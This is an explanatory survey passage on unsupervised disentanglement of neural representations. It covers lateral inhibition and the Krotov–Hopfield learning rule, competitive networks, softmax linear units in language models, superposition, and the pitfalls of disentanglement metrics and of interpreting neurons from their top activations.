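# Unsupervised disentanglement of neural representations: lateral inhibition, capsules, mutual information losses and Hessian regularisation

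## What it means for one unit to respond to one factor

Unsupervised disentanglement is a family of methods for training neural networks so that each internal unit responds to one property of the data, with no labels to identify those properties. A neural network passes an input, such as a picture, through layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers. The list is a representation of the input, and each number is the value of one unit. The factors of the data are the properties that vary from one input to the next. A representation is disentangled when each unit responds to at most one factor.

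Suppose each picture in a set shows one white disc on a black background, and only the disc's horizontal position, s1, and size, s2, vary. A picture of 64 by 64 pixels has 4,096 brightness values, but s1 and s2 describe it completely. *Early Visual Concept Learning with Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2016) used a somewhat richer set, flat shapes that vary in position, scale and rotation, and tested each unit by plotting its average activation against one factor at a time. A unit whose curve rises with position and stays flat for size responds to position alone.

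The aim is older than that experiment. *Representation Learning* (2012), a review of the field, recommended separating as many factors as possible while discarding as little information as is practical, and distinguished this from invariance. A disc detector that responds the same way wherever the disc sits is invariant to position, but it discards information about position that another task may need.

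A second motive comes from interpretability research, which tries to explain in human terms what happens inside a network. In *Toward Transparent AI*, Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022) reviewed over 300 works and divided the methods into post hoc ones, which analyse a finished network, and intrinsic ones, which build interpretability in during training. The intrinsic methods they list include lateral inhibition (the suppression of a unit by other active units in its layer), capsules (groups of units that jointly represent one object or part), losses based on mutual information, and penalties on the Hessian (a matrix of second derivatives). None of these needs labels for the factors, whereas supervised methods such as concept bottlenecks train a layer's units to match concepts that people chose beforehand.

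### Neurons and latent units

The methods are used in two settings. In one, the units are neurons inside a network trained for another purpose, such as classifying photographs or predicting the next word of a text. Nobody has a list of the factors, so researchers look at the inputs that activate a neuron and guess what those inputs have in common. Interpretability researchers usually speak of "features" here instead of factors, and the meaning changes too, because position has some value in every picture of the disc, while a feature such as a dog's snout is absent from most photographs.

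In the other setting, the units are the latent variables of a generative model. The vector of these units is a short code, and the generator is the function that turns the code into data. The data are often computer-drawn pictures, so experimenters know the value of every factor, and there are few factors to find. In *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) gave every model in their large comparison ten latent units. Success at that scale is weak evidence that a method would work on a layer with thousands of neurons and an unknown number of features.

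### The aligned code and the rotated code

Suppose that s1 and s2 vary independently, each symmetrically about zero and with variance one. The aligned code for a picture is (s1, s2), one factor per unit. The rotated code mixes both factors into both units:

u1 = (s1 + s2)/√2, u2 = (s1 − s2)/√2.

This is a 45-degree rotation with one axis flipped, though the flip does not affect the argument. Applying the same formulas to u1 and u2 gives back s1 and s2, so the rotated code keeps all the information. A generator can undo the mixing in its first layer and draw exactly the same pictures. But raising u1 alone both moves the disc to the right and enlarges it, so only the aligned code is disentangled. Order and scale do not matter, so (s2, −3·s1) is also disentangled. To favour disentanglement, a training method's objective must give the aligned code a better value than the rotated one.

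This test assumes that position and size are the factors. If the factors were instead "position plus size" and "position minus size", the rotated code would be disentangled and the aligned code mixed. *How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (2019) makes the same point with rectangles, which can be described by length and width or by other pairs of quantities, such as area and proportions. The paper therefore measures disentanglement relative to factors that people have fixed in advance. Locatello and colleagues proved that it is impossible to choose between such codes from the data alone, without further assumptions about the model and the data.

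Disentanglement has no agreed definition. *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2024) describes two competing ones. The first, which the literature calls modularity, requires that a change in one unit correspond to a change in one factor. The second, called compactness, requires that a change in one factor alter only one unit. The code (s1, s1, s2), which stores position (s1) twice, is modular but not compact. The literature often adds explicitness, meaning that the code retains all the information about the factors. Modularity is central to disentanglement for most of the methods, but it is of little use by itself, because a code whose units never change is perfectly modular. *Mechanistic Independence* (2025) places the requirement on the generator instead, so that varying one learned component must change the output exactly as varying the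 corresponding true factors would.

The disc example also implicitly relies on the factors being independent. Almudévar and Ortega point out that most banana-shaped fruit is yellow. A unit that encodes only the shape of a fruit therefore still carries information about its colour. When factors are dependent, a unit can carry information about two of them even if the encoder has not mixed them.

### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

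A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated features. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes one that responds to cat heads, the fronts of cars and paws, and reports that such neurons are especially common in language models. An observer cannot tell from the neuron's firing alone which feature is present, and an explanation that mentions only one feature is often wrong.

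It is not obvious that neurons should match features in the first place. Consider a layer that multiplies its input x by a matrix W1 and passes the result directly to another multiplication by W2. For any invertible matrix M,

(W2 M⁻¹)(M W1) x = W2 W1 x.

If the representation in a purely linear layer is rotated and the next step undoes the rotation, the output stays the same but every unit in between has a new value. The individual axes therefore have no particular meaning. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls this a non-privileged basis and gives word embeddings, the vectors that represent words in a language model, as the standard case.

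Many hidden layers differ because they apply a nonlinear function to each unit separately. The most common is the ReLU, which keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero. Given the activations (1, −1), a ReLU returns (1, 0). If the activations are first rotated using the formulas for the rotated code, they become (0, √2). The ReLU leaves these values unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). The computation therefore depends on the neuron axes, which form a privileged basis. This makes it plausible, but not guaranteed, that features will line up with neurons.

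The superposition hypothesis offers one explanation of why units often respond to more than one factor: networks store more features than they have neurons, as overlapping directions in activation space. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case. Two features, f1 and f2, are each independently 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and a single unit holds h = f1 − f2. Reading f1 as ReLU(h) and f2 as ReLU(−h) gives the right answer unless both features are present, which happens with probability p². At p = 0.05, this readout leaves about 5% of each feature's variance unexplained, while the best linear readout leaves half unexplained however rare the features are. Features can therefore share a unit with little error when they are sparse and a nonlinearity can filter out the interference.

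Elhage and colleagues showed that training produces arrangements of this sort. They trained a toy network to compress 20 features into 5 units and reconstruct them through a ReLU. When the features were dense, the network represented only the five most important. As the features became sparser, it stored additional ones in directions that were no longer perpendicular, at first in pairs pointing opposite ways.

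It is less clear whether the same thing explains the polysemantic neurons of large models. Polysemantic neurons do not imply superposition. In the rotated code, both units respond to both factors, yet there are only two directions, one for s1 and one for s2, and they are perpendicular. Shi and colleagues also review work by Lecomte and colleagues on models with enough dimensions to give every feature its own. In these models, random initialisation could place several features near the same neuron, and regularisation or noise could keep them there. Nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still treats superposition in language models as a hypothesis.

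The cause affects what a training method can achieve. If a layer holds a rotated code, some rotation would give every factor its own unit, and the method only has to find that rotation. If the layer holds more features than neurons, no rotation can give each feature its own neuron, and a method that requires one feature per neuron must either widen the layer or lose some features.

### Generative models and the mathematics behind them

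In an autoencoder, an encoder network maps a picture to a code, and a decoder network, which serves as the generator, maps the code back to a picture. Training reduces the difference between the original picture and its reconstruction. This difference cannot distinguish the aligned code from the rotated one, because both allow a perfect reconstruction.

In a variational autoencoder (VAE) the encoder produces a probability distribution q(z|x) over codes z for each picture x, typically a mean and a variance for each latent unit. Training maximises the average over the data of

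E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)),

where E denotes the average over codes drawn from q(z|x). The first term rewards accurate reconstruction from a sampled code. The second is a charge for departing from a fixed distribution p(z), the prior, which is usually a set of independent standard Gaussians. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another:

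KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(z) log(q(z)/p(z)),

with an integral in place of the sum for continuous variables. It is never negative, it equals zero only when the two distributions coincide, and swapping q and p generally changes its value.

A generative adversarial network (GAN) has no encoder. Its generator turns random codes into pictures, a discriminator network learns to distinguish these from real pictures, and the generator learns to make the discriminator fail. *Variational Inference of Disentangled Latent Concepts from Unlabeled Observations* (2017) describes the missing encoder as a serious handicap for disentanglement, because a GAN offers no effective way to infer the code of a given picture.

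Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. It is the KL divergence between their joint distribution and the product of their separate distributions, and it is zero exactly when the variables are independent. The dSprites data set, a standard collection of drawn shapes, has 32 horizontal positions (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018, *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*). If all 32 are equally likely, the uncertainty about position is log₂ 32 = 5 bits. A unit whose value identifies the position exactly has 5 bits of mutual information with it, and a unit that follows only size has none. Total correlation applies the same comparison to a whole code. It is the KL divergence between the joint distribution of all the units and the product of their individual distributions, and it is zero only when the units are independent.

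Two matrices of derivatives describe how a generator responds to small changes in its code. In the Jacobian, the entry in row i and column j is the rate at which pixel i brightens as unit j increases. Each column can therefore be viewed as a picture. For s1, the picture is bright along the right edge of the disc and dark along the left, and for s2 it is a bright ring around the whole edge. Under the rotated code, the columns are the sum and the difference of these two pictures, divided by √2.

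The Hessian contains the second derivatives of a single output, say one pixel, with respect to every pair of units. Its off-diagonal entries measure interaction, or how much changing one unit alters the effect of changing another. The entry for s1 and s2 is zero if the pixel's brightness is a function of s1 plus a function of s2, and 1 if the brightness is the product s1·s2.

### Scores for disentanglement

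The training methods use no labels, but the usual scores need them to compare the units with the true values of the factors. For each factor, the mutual information gap subtracts the second-highest mutual information with any unit from the highest, then divides the difference by the factor's entropy (its total uncertainty). The score is the average over all factors. DCI disentanglement trains a model to predict the factors from the code and measures how much each unit's importance in those predictions is concentrated on a single factor. The mean correlation coefficient is the average absolute correlation between units and factors under the one-to-one pairing that makes this average highest.

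The aligned code scores 1 on all three metrics. Under the rotated code, both units are equally informative about each factor, so the mutual information gap is 0, and DCI disentanglement is also 0 if the predictor weights the two units equally. The mean correlation coefficient is still 1/√2, or about 0.71, because each unit correlates with both factors, so a score of 0.7 can come from a code in which every unit mixes all the factors.

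Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, found worse cases by scoring codes they had constructed by hand. The mean correlation coefficient of a mixed code reached 0.97 when the true factors were strongly correlated with each other. Pure noise scored 0.83 on the same metric when the code had half as many units as there were samples. DCI disentanglement was misleading in a different way, rising from about 0.42 to about 0.80 for linearly mixed codes as the number of units grew from 1.5 to 10 times the number of factors. Joshi and colleagues recommend reporting the score of a random code next to that of the trained one.

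## Competing hidden units: inhibition inside a learning rule

Physiologists discovered lateral inhibition in the eyes of the horseshoe crab and the cat. *Lateral Inhibition in the Vertebrate Retina* (Kramer and Davenport, 2015) describes its typical sign, which is that enlarging a small spot of light on the retina weakens the response, because the newly lit surroundings inhibit the centre. The effect sharpens contrast at edges. Modellers later used inhibition to make units learn different things. Under Hebb's principle, a connection grows stronger when the neurons at its two ends are active together. If every unit in a layer follows this principle on the same inputs, they may all learn the same pattern. In a 1990 model by Földiák, which *Unsupervised learning by a nonlinear network* (2018) places among the forerunners of its own model, every unit inhibited every other. The inhibitory connections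 followed an anti-Hebbian rule, under which the inhibition between two units grew when they were active together, so that their later responses depended less on each other.

### The Krotov–Hopfield rule

Krotov and Hopfield (2018), in *Unsupervised Learning by Competing Hidden Units*, asked whether a layer could learn useful features without labels and without backpropagation, the standard method of computing weight changes from the errors at the network's output. They wanted a rule that a biological synapse could plausibly follow, in which the change to a weight depends only on the two neurons it connects. Competition between the units in the layer leads them to learn different features.

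Each hidden unit has a list of weights W, one for each input value in v. Its input current is

I = ⟨W, v⟩ = Σ |Wi|^(p−2) · Wi · vi.

For p = 2 this is the ordinary weighted sum. A larger p gives large weights more influence. The currents then drive the activities h of the hidden units, which inhibit one another. With three units A, B and C, the activity of A follows

τ · dhA/dt = IA − w · (r(hB) + r(hC)) − hA,

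where r is the ReLU, w is the strength of the inhibition, and τ sets the speed. B and C follow the same equation with the letters exchanged. Krotov and Hopfield set w high enough that only a small fraction of the units still have positive activity once the layer has settled.

Learning uses these settled activities. In small steps, and with the radius of the sphere (explained below) set to 1, each weight changes by

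ΔWi = ε · g(h) · (vi − I · Wi),

where ε is a small learning rate. The function g is positive when h exceeds a threshold, negative when h lies between zero and the threshold, and zero when h is below zero. A strongly active unit therefore moves towards the input, a weakly active unit moves away from it, and a silenced unit stays put.

The term −I · Wi stops the weights from growing without limit. Let L be the sum of |Wi|^p over all the weights of one unit. L changes at a rate proportional to g · I · (1 − L). As long as g · I is positive, L grows when it is below 1 and shrinks when it is above 1, so the weights end up on the surface L = 1, which is an ordinary sphere when p = 2. For a unit moving away from the input, g · I is usually negative and this argument fails, but Krotov and Hopfield found that the weights still converge to the sphere if these negative steps are small enough. With p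 = 2 and g proportional to the current, the rule reduces to Oja's rule, an older Hebbian rule for a single unit.

Waiting for the activities to settle on every example is slow, so the experiments skipped the inhibition equation and ranked the units by current instead. The unit with the largest current gets g = 1, the k-th largest gets g = −Δ, and all others get 0. This also makes it possible to average the updates over a batch of examples.

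Suppose there are two inputs, v = (0.8, 0.6), with p = 2, ε = 0.1, k = 2 and Δ = 0.4. The inhibition strength w, which only the slow version needs, is 0.5.

| Unit | Weights before | Current | Settled activity (slow version) | g (fast version) | Weights after (fast version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 0.8 | 0.67 | 1 | (1, 0.06) |
| B | (0, 1) | 0.6 | 0.27 | −0.4 | (−0.032, 1) |
| C | (0.6, −0.8) | 0 | −0.47 | 0 | (0.6, −0.8) |

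For A, the bracket in the rule is (0.8, 0.6) − 0.8 · (1, 0) = (0, 0.6), and the step is a tenth of that. The next time this input appears, A's current will rise from 0.8 to 0.836, and B's will fall from 0.6 to about 0.574. B also acquires a negative weight, although both inputs are positive. The slow version with a threshold of 0.5 would move the units in the same directions, since inhibition leaves A above the threshold, B below it and C silent.

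### Results on digits and photographs

Krotov and Hopfield tested the fast version on MNIST, a standard set of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. They trained 2,000 hidden units on 60,000 digits without labels, with p = 4 and Δ = 0.4. They then froze these weights and trained only an output layer, with labels, to classify the digits. The network misclassified 1.52% of the 10,000 test digits. A network of the same size they trained end to end by backpropagation misclassified about 1.5%, and earlier biologically inspired methods had misclassified between 1.94% and 5%. Labels may still have influenced the hidden layer indirectly, because Krotov and Hopfield chose settings such as p and Δ using a validation set.

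The hidden units no longer inhibit one another after training. When the network classifies a digit, each unit passes its weighted sum through a ReLU and raises the result to a power n. The best n was about 4.5, so doubling the sum makes the response about 23 times as large. This steep response curve keeps some competition between units in the trained network.

The result was weaker on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Test error was 49.25%, against 44.74% for the network trained end to end. Both errors are high because neither network had information about which pixels are neighbours.

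Each unit has one weight per pixel, so its learned weights can be viewed as an image. Some of the MNIST units resemble whole digits. Others respond to a slanted line or a corner, and one counts as evidence for a 7 and against a 0. Among 20 randomly chosen units, the largest positive weight was 0.585 and the largest negative one was −0.48, so the units encode where ink is absent as well as where it is present. The weights are zero at the edges of the image, where there is almost never any ink, whereas the network trained end to end has large weights there. For CIFAR-10, Krotov and Hopfield describe the units as "a diverse collection of features and prototypes of the training images".

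### Different units are not necessarily disentangled units

Inhibition keeps two units from becoming selective for the same pattern, but a unit may still learn a prototype that combines several factors.

For p = 2, we can find what a unit in the fast version converges to by setting its average update to zero. Its weights must then point in the same direction as the average of g · v. This average is proportional to the sum of the pictures on which the unit came first, minus Δ times the sum of those on which it came k-th. The unit therefore becomes a template for the first group of pictures, with the second partly subtracted.

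In the disc example, this works against disentanglement. If white pixels have the value 1, black pixels have the value 0 and the disc covers 400 of the 4,096 pixels, a unit with weight 1/64 on every pixel has a current of 400/64 = 6.25. Its response depends on the disc's size but not its position, as long as the whole disc is in the picture, which is what disentanglement requires. But a template with weight 1/20 on the 400 pixels of this disc has a current of 20, and a template of the same size that covers only half of the disc has a current of 10. The templates win and move closer to the discs they already match, while the size unit never wins and so never receives the winner's update. With enough units, the layer will tend to divide the discs into small groups, such as small discs on the left and large discs on the right, so that each unit's response depends on both s1 and s2.

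The rule also does not favour the aligned code when the layer receives the two factors directly. Suppose s1 and s2 are Gaussian and p = 2. Currents then depend only on lengths and angles, which rotation does not change, so a pair of units that follow s1 and s2 has no advantage over the same pair rotated by 45 degrees. With p = 4 the input axes do matter, but in an image network those axes are pixels rather than the factors.

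Competition is better suited to a different kind of factor, the presence or absence of a part. Földiák's bars problem is the usual test. Each picture is a random combination of horizontal and vertical bars, and a network succeeds if each unit comes to detect one bar. Gerhard, Savin and Triesch solved it in 2009 with adaptive lateral inhibition and a mechanism that regulates the properties of each neuron. In *Unsupervised learning by a nonlinear network*, changing the competition settings made the learned features look more like "parts" or more like "wholes".

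*Pre-integration lateral inhibition enhances unsupervised learning* (Spratling and Johnson, 2002) argues that competition between outputs is the wrong mechanism for overlapping parts. If one unit represents the pattern "ab" and another "abc", where each letter is an input and each unit's weights sum to 1, both units respond to "abc" with strength 1, and competition can only pick one at random. The Krotov–Hopfield sphere avoids this tie, since for p = 2 the responses are √2 and √3. It does not help when an input contains several known parts, because the fast version of the learning rule still moves only one unit towards the whole input.

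Spratling and Johnson instead let each active unit block its preferred inputs from reaching the other units. For two units, the response of the first is

y1 = Σ r(wi1 · xi − α · wi2 · y2),

where xi is an input, wi1 and wi2 are the two units' weights for it, and α is the strength of the inhibition. The subtraction happens separately for each input, before the unit adds them up. They trained a fuller version with six units on six overlapping patterns 25 times, and in every run each pattern got its own unit. When they then presented "abcd", the units for "ab" and "cd" responded together, although the input overlaps heavily with "abc", which also had a unit. This is much closer to one unit per factor, but with only six inputs.

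More recent work has added the Krotov–Hopfield rule to other training methods. *Neuromodulation via Krotov-Hopfield Improves Accuracy and Robustness of RBMs* (Tambaş, Subaşı and Kabakçıoğlu, 2025) applies it to restricted Boltzmann machines, generative networks with one visible and one hidden layer and no connections within a layer. The method inserts a Krotov–Hopfield update between ordinary training steps and gradually reduces the update's size to zero. On MNIST with 500 hidden units, the best accuracy rose from 95.8% to 97.0%. Random corrections of the same size gave no such gain.

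Tambaş and colleagues also measured how similar the hidden units were, by taking the cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) between each unit's weights and those of the most similar other unit. The average was 0.41 in the standard machine and 0.35 in the version where the hidden units competed, so competition made the units somewhat more distinct. However, this measure cannot show whether a unit follows a single factor. *Supervised Hebbian Class Networks* (2026) also combines Hebbian learning with competition, and credits Krotov and Hopfield with the idea that competition can decide which hidden neurons learn from an input. But it reintroduces labels by assigning neurons in the hidden layers to classes.

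### Competition in networks trained with labels

Other designs keep backpropagation and build the competition into the network. *Compete to Compute* (Srivastava, Masci and colleagues, 2013) divides each layer into blocks of two neurons. In each block, the neuron with the higher activation passes its value on and the other outputs zero, so (0.8, 0.5) becomes (0.8, 0). Errors flow back only through the winners. This "local winner-take-all" network reached 1.28% test error on MNIST, against 1.43% for a ReLU network. Top-k activation, a later, related method, keeps a fixed number of winners.

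Srivastava and colleagues found that different inputs used different parts of the network. When they trained it on the digits 0 to 4 and then on 5 to 9, its error on the first group rose from 1.55% to 6.12%, compared with a rise from 1.30% to 16.63% in a ReLU network. Training also reduced the overlap between the sets of neurons that different digits activated, though similar digits such as 3 and 8 still shared more neurons than dissimilar ones such as 1 and 2. In *Understanding Locally Competitive Networks* (2014), they argued that ReLU networks divide up similarly, since only part of the network is active for any one input. But this specialisation is by class, and each neuron in a set that responds to 3s may still mix slant, thickness and size.

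Cao, Huang and colleagues, in *Lateral Inhibition-Inspired Convolutional Neural Network for Visual Attention and Saliency Detection* (2018), left the network's weights alone. They took a finished image classifier and computed the gradient of one class score, say "dog", with respect to the neurons in each layer. At each location they kept the largest gradient x and compared it with an inhibition value computed from the surrounding square, seven locations wide:

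0.1 · e^(−x̄) + 0.9 · Σ d · e^(−d) · r(x′ − x).

Here x̄ is the mean gradient in the square, x′ is the gradient at a neighbouring location, and d is the distance to it. If x did not exceed this value, they switched off all the neurons at that location. They then ran the classifier again to produce a map of the object. The highest point of the map fell on an object of the right class in 85.3% of cases, compared with 80.0% for the best earlier method they tested. The technique shows where the evidence for a class lies in a picture, but does not change what any neuron has learned to detect.

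In *Learning local discrete features in explainable-by-design convolutional neural networks*, Kaplanoglou and Diamantaras (2024) did change what the neurons learn, by adding a layer that multiplies the activations a at each location by 1 + softmax(a). The softmax turns a list of numbers into positive shares that sum to 1, with most of the total going to the largest. The layer changes the activations (3, 1, 0) to about (5.5, 1.1, 0). No positive activation gets smaller, so "inhibition" is a loose description. The strongest neuron gains most, and they proved that it also receives larger weight updates than the others. A softmax also provides the competition in the softmax linear units of some language models.

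On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 91.59% to 91.88% in a 20-layer network and from 94.38% to 94.6% in a 100-layer one. The two versions of each network could differ in weight decay, a penalty on large weights, so the layer may not account for the whole gain. To explain a prediction, Kaplanoglou and Diamantaras record which neurons respond most strongly at each location, and in what order. Because this method uses ranked groups of neurons, it does not require any single neuron to have a meaning.

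## Softmax linear units: inhibition inside a language model

The softmax linear unit, or SoLU, drops the 1 from Kaplanoglou and Diamantaras's multiplier, 1 + softmax(x):

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x).

The softmax linear unit changes the activations (3, 1, 0) to about (2.53, 0.11, 0). The strongest neuron keeps most of its value and the next loses nearly all of its own, which is much closer to lateral inhibition. Elhage and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, introduced the function in *Softmax Linear Units* to make the neurons of language models easier to understand.

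The models are transformers, the standard networks for language. A transformer reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Its layers combine attention, which moves information between positions in the text, with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that processes each position separately. The MLP multiplies its input by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function and multiplies by a second matrix. The neurons are the values between the two matrices. Efforts to reverse-engineer transformers had stalled at the MLPs because many of these neurons are polysemantic.

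Many transformers use the nonlinear function GeLU, which is approximately x · sigmoid(1.7x). The sigmoid converts each neuron's input into a fraction between 0 and 1, so the neuron's output depends only on its own input. With SoLU, a neuron's fraction also falls when the inputs to other neurons in the layer rise. This inhibition remains in the finished network, unlike the competition in the Krotov–Hopfield rule, and backpropagation trains the weights with it in place.

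### Why SoLU prefers the aligned code

Suppose a layer has two neurons and must represent s1 = 4 and s2 = 0. The aligned code stores s1 on a single neuron as (4, 0), and SoLU returns about (3.93, 0). The rotated code, (2.83, 2.83), has the same length, but each neuron gets half the softmax, so SoLU returns (1.41, 1.41), which has length 2. SoLU therefore distinguishes the two codes, and a network that uses the aligned one passes on a signal nearly twice as strong.

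This preference depends on the factors rarely being large together. If s1 and s2 are both 4, SoLU reduces the aligned code (4, 4) to (2, 2) but barely changes the rotated code, from (5.66, 0) to (5.64, 0). In language, most features are absent from most text. If two features are each present with probability 0.05, independently, exactly one is present 9.5% of the time and both are present only 0.25% of the time, so the aligned code does better on average. The disc's position, however, is never absent, and half of its values are negative. SoLU reduces (−4, 0) to about (−0.07, 0), which erases most of the information about discs on the left.

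The penalty for mixing is larger in a wider layer. Suppose a layer has 3,072 neurons, all at zero except those that carry one feature of length 10. SoLU leaves a length of about 8.8 if the feature is on one neuron, but only about 2.2 if it is split equally between two. SoLU suppresses weak signals even when they are not split, and a lone activation of 4 in the same layer keeps less than 2% of its value.

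### The cost in performance

Elhage and colleagues found that a model with SoLU alone generally performed like an ordinary model 30 to 50% smaller, and that the drop in performance was greater for larger models. They then added a LayerNorm directly after SoLU. LayerNorm is a standard step that subtracts the mean of a layer's values and divides by their standard deviation. They hoped the added LayerNorm would correct the scale of the activations and make training easier, and it eliminated the drop in performance.

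They compared this combined version with ordinary transformers at sizes from 10 million to 50 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). At every size, the SoLU model performed like an ordinary model between 0.95 and 1.05 times as large, and at 50 billion parameters the ratio was 1.01. Loss, the measure of prediction error that training reduces, ranged from 1.6 to 3 and mostly differed by no more than 0.01 between the two kinds of model. Scores on seven benchmarks were similar overall, though SoLU seemed better at arithmetic and worse at trivia questions. SoLU slowed training by less than 1%.

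The comparison may slightly understate SoLU's performance, because all the training settings came from the ordinary models. Equal performance matters for adoption. The largest models cost millions of dollars to train, and Elhage and colleagues doubted that companies would pay millions more to make up for a weaker architecture, however interpretable it was.

### The blinded study of 660 neurons

*Softmax Linear Units* tested whether SoLU made neurons easier to understand in models with 1, 16, 24, 40 and 64 layers. At each size, it compared 60 randomly chosen neurons from the SoLU model with 60 from the ordinary one. For each neuron, an evaluator saw about 20 passages, each a few paragraphs long, in which the neuron fired strongly, with shades of red marking how strongly it fired on each token. The evaluator had one to two minutes to find a single rule or category, such as the word "apple"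 or any phrase about music. The neuron counted as interpretable if that rule or category explained at least 80% of the strongest firings. The evaluators had co-written the paper, but they saw the neurons in random order and did not know which model each came from.

In the models with up to 40 layers, about 35% of the ordinary neurons and about 60% of the SoLU neurons passed. In the 64-layer model, which has 50 billion parameters, the figures were 33% and 42%. With 60 neurons per model, the standard error of the difference between two models is about 9 percentage points, so chance alone could explain the gap at 64 layers, but it is unlikely to explain a gap of about 25 points that recurred at four smaller sizes.

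Elhage and colleagues do not know why the benefit shrank. They had the impression that the largest model's neurons represented more sophisticated concepts, which an evaluator might miss in two minutes. Another possibility is that SoLU has less effect in very deep networks.

The SoLU models also had an extra LayerNorm, so the study included a control sample of 60 neurons from a 16-layer model with the LayerNorm but without SoLU. The share of interpretable neurons in this sample was about halfway between those of the ordinary and the SoLU models. The extra LayerNorm alone may therefore account for about half of the improvement, though one sample of 60 neurons gives only a rough estimate.

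The three evaluators applied different standards. All three passed about 60% of SoLU neurons, but the first passed about 20% of ordinary neurons and the other two about 40%. When they compared notes afterwards, the first evaluator seemed to have been less willing to ignore weak activations. The evaluators also saw counterexamples only when these happened to occur in the same passage as an example, so a neuron that fired on only some phrases about music could pass as a neuron for music in general.

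The interpretations of some individual neurons have better support. In a one-layer model, a neuron's output feeds almost directly into the prediction of the next token, so its effect on that prediction can confirm or refute an interpretation. One neuron fired on base64, an encoding that writes data as strings of letters, digits and a few symbols. As expected of a base64 neuron, it also made random mixed-case strings more likely as the next token and common English words less likely.

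In the larger models, Elhage and colleagues found separate early neurons for the word "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans. A neuron in the middle layers fired on numbers only when they were counts of people. One in the last layer fired on the token "st" and raised the probability of "rag", helping to spell "stragglers". The researchers had made almost no progress in understanding the first MLP layer of ordinary models, but they quickly understood many neurons in that layer of the SoLU models. They did not search ordinary models in the same way for comparison.

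### How LayerNorm undoes the suppression

LayerNorm's output does not depend on the overall scale of its input. If every value in a layer doubles, so do the mean and the standard deviation, and the output stays the same. LayerNorm therefore reverses the shrinking that SoLU uses to penalise mixed features.

A layer of four neurons shows the effect. One feature lies on a single neuron, and another of the same length is split equally between two. The calculation leaves out the learned rescaling that usually follows LayerNorm.

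| Step | Feature on one neuron | Feature split between two |
|---|---|---|
| Input | (4, 0, 0, 0) | (2.83, 2.83, 0, 0) |
| After SoLU | (3.79, 0, 0, 0) | (1.34, 1.34, 0, 0) |
| After LayerNorm | (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58) | (1, 1, −1, −1) |

After SoLU, the split feature is half as long as the other. LayerNorm then gives both a length of 2. Applying LayerNorm directly to the split input would also have given (1, 1, −1, −1), so SoLU makes no difference to the split feature's final output.

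The same reasoning applies to the softmax. The softmax share of neuron i is e^(xi) divided by the sum of e^(xj) over all neurons j in the layer. That sum is the same for every neuron, so dividing by it only changes the overall scale, and

LN(SoLU(x)) = LN(x · e^x),

where LN stands for LayerNorm. The rest of the network would receive the same values if each neuron computed x · e^x on its own, with no reference to its neighbours. The division matters only to a person who reads the activations before the LayerNorm, as the evaluators did.

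The steepness of x · e^x remains. It turns 2 into about 15 and 6 into about 2,421, so a ratio of 3 becomes a ratio of 164. If a feature drives its own neuron to 6 while a mixed feature drives two others to 2, the mixed feature has almost no influence on the next layer. When the first feature is absent, LayerNorm scales the mixed one up to full strength. Elhage and colleagues therefore suspect that SoLU models contain two tiers of features, with neuron-aligned features dominating whenever they are present and mixed features taking effect when they are not.

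They looked for the hidden tier by comparing text examples at different activation strengths, before and after LayerNorm. One author studied a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right", especially in descriptions of body parts, and sorted about a thousand examples by whether they fitted this description. Among weak activations, unrelated examples were much more common after LayerNorm than before it. This was an informal check of one neuron, and the author did not sort the examples blind, though other neurons seemed to show the same pattern. If the suspicion is right, someone who studies only the SoLU activations could believe they had understood the whole layer while missing features that the model relies on.

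### Superposition and the missing performance

The performance results may help explain why neurons are polysemantic. Giving each feature its own neuron should hurt performance if the layer holds more features than neurons, but not if the features are simply rotated out of alignment with the neurons. Performance fell, then recovered once LayerNorm let mixed features through again. Elhage and colleagues call this moderate, circumstantial evidence for superposition.

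The same numbers have other possible explanations. SoLU also makes perfectly aligned features suppress each other, as when (4, 4) becomes (2, 2), so it would weaken the signal even in a layer with a neuron for every feature. And LayerNorm may have helped partly by correcting the scale of the activations, which was the original reason for adding it.

Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, conjecture that SoLU lowers the capacity of a model's hidden layers, a difference that benchmarks of the complete model do not easily reveal. They connected the early layers of one small model to the later layers of another through a trained linear map and measured how much the loss increased. In models with three and four layers, feeding SoLU representations into a GeLU model increased the loss more than the reverse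 at every layer they tried. Difficulty in training the map does not seem to be the cause, because connecting a SoLU model to itself worked better than connecting a GeLU model to itself. Their largest model had only 13 million parameters.

Even if SoLU leaves fewer polysemantic neurons, it may not have reduced superposition, because the two can change separately. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) measures superposition by estimating how many neurons a layer would need to hold its features without interference, then dividing that by the number it has. Dropout, a training technique that randomly switches neurons off, lowered this ratio. Yet earlier work cited in the paper had found that such noise can make neurons polysemantic, because it encourages redundant encoding.

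### The trouble with judging neurons by their strongest activations

The blinded study relied on the passages that activated each neuron most. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) had already shown in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that such passages can be misleading. They examined units in the final layer of BERT, an earlier language model, using sentences from four collections of text. Among questions from the website Quora, the sentences that activated unit 221 most were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia they were about dated historical events, and in novels they were about characters pulling documents or walkie-talkies out of briefcases and pockets.

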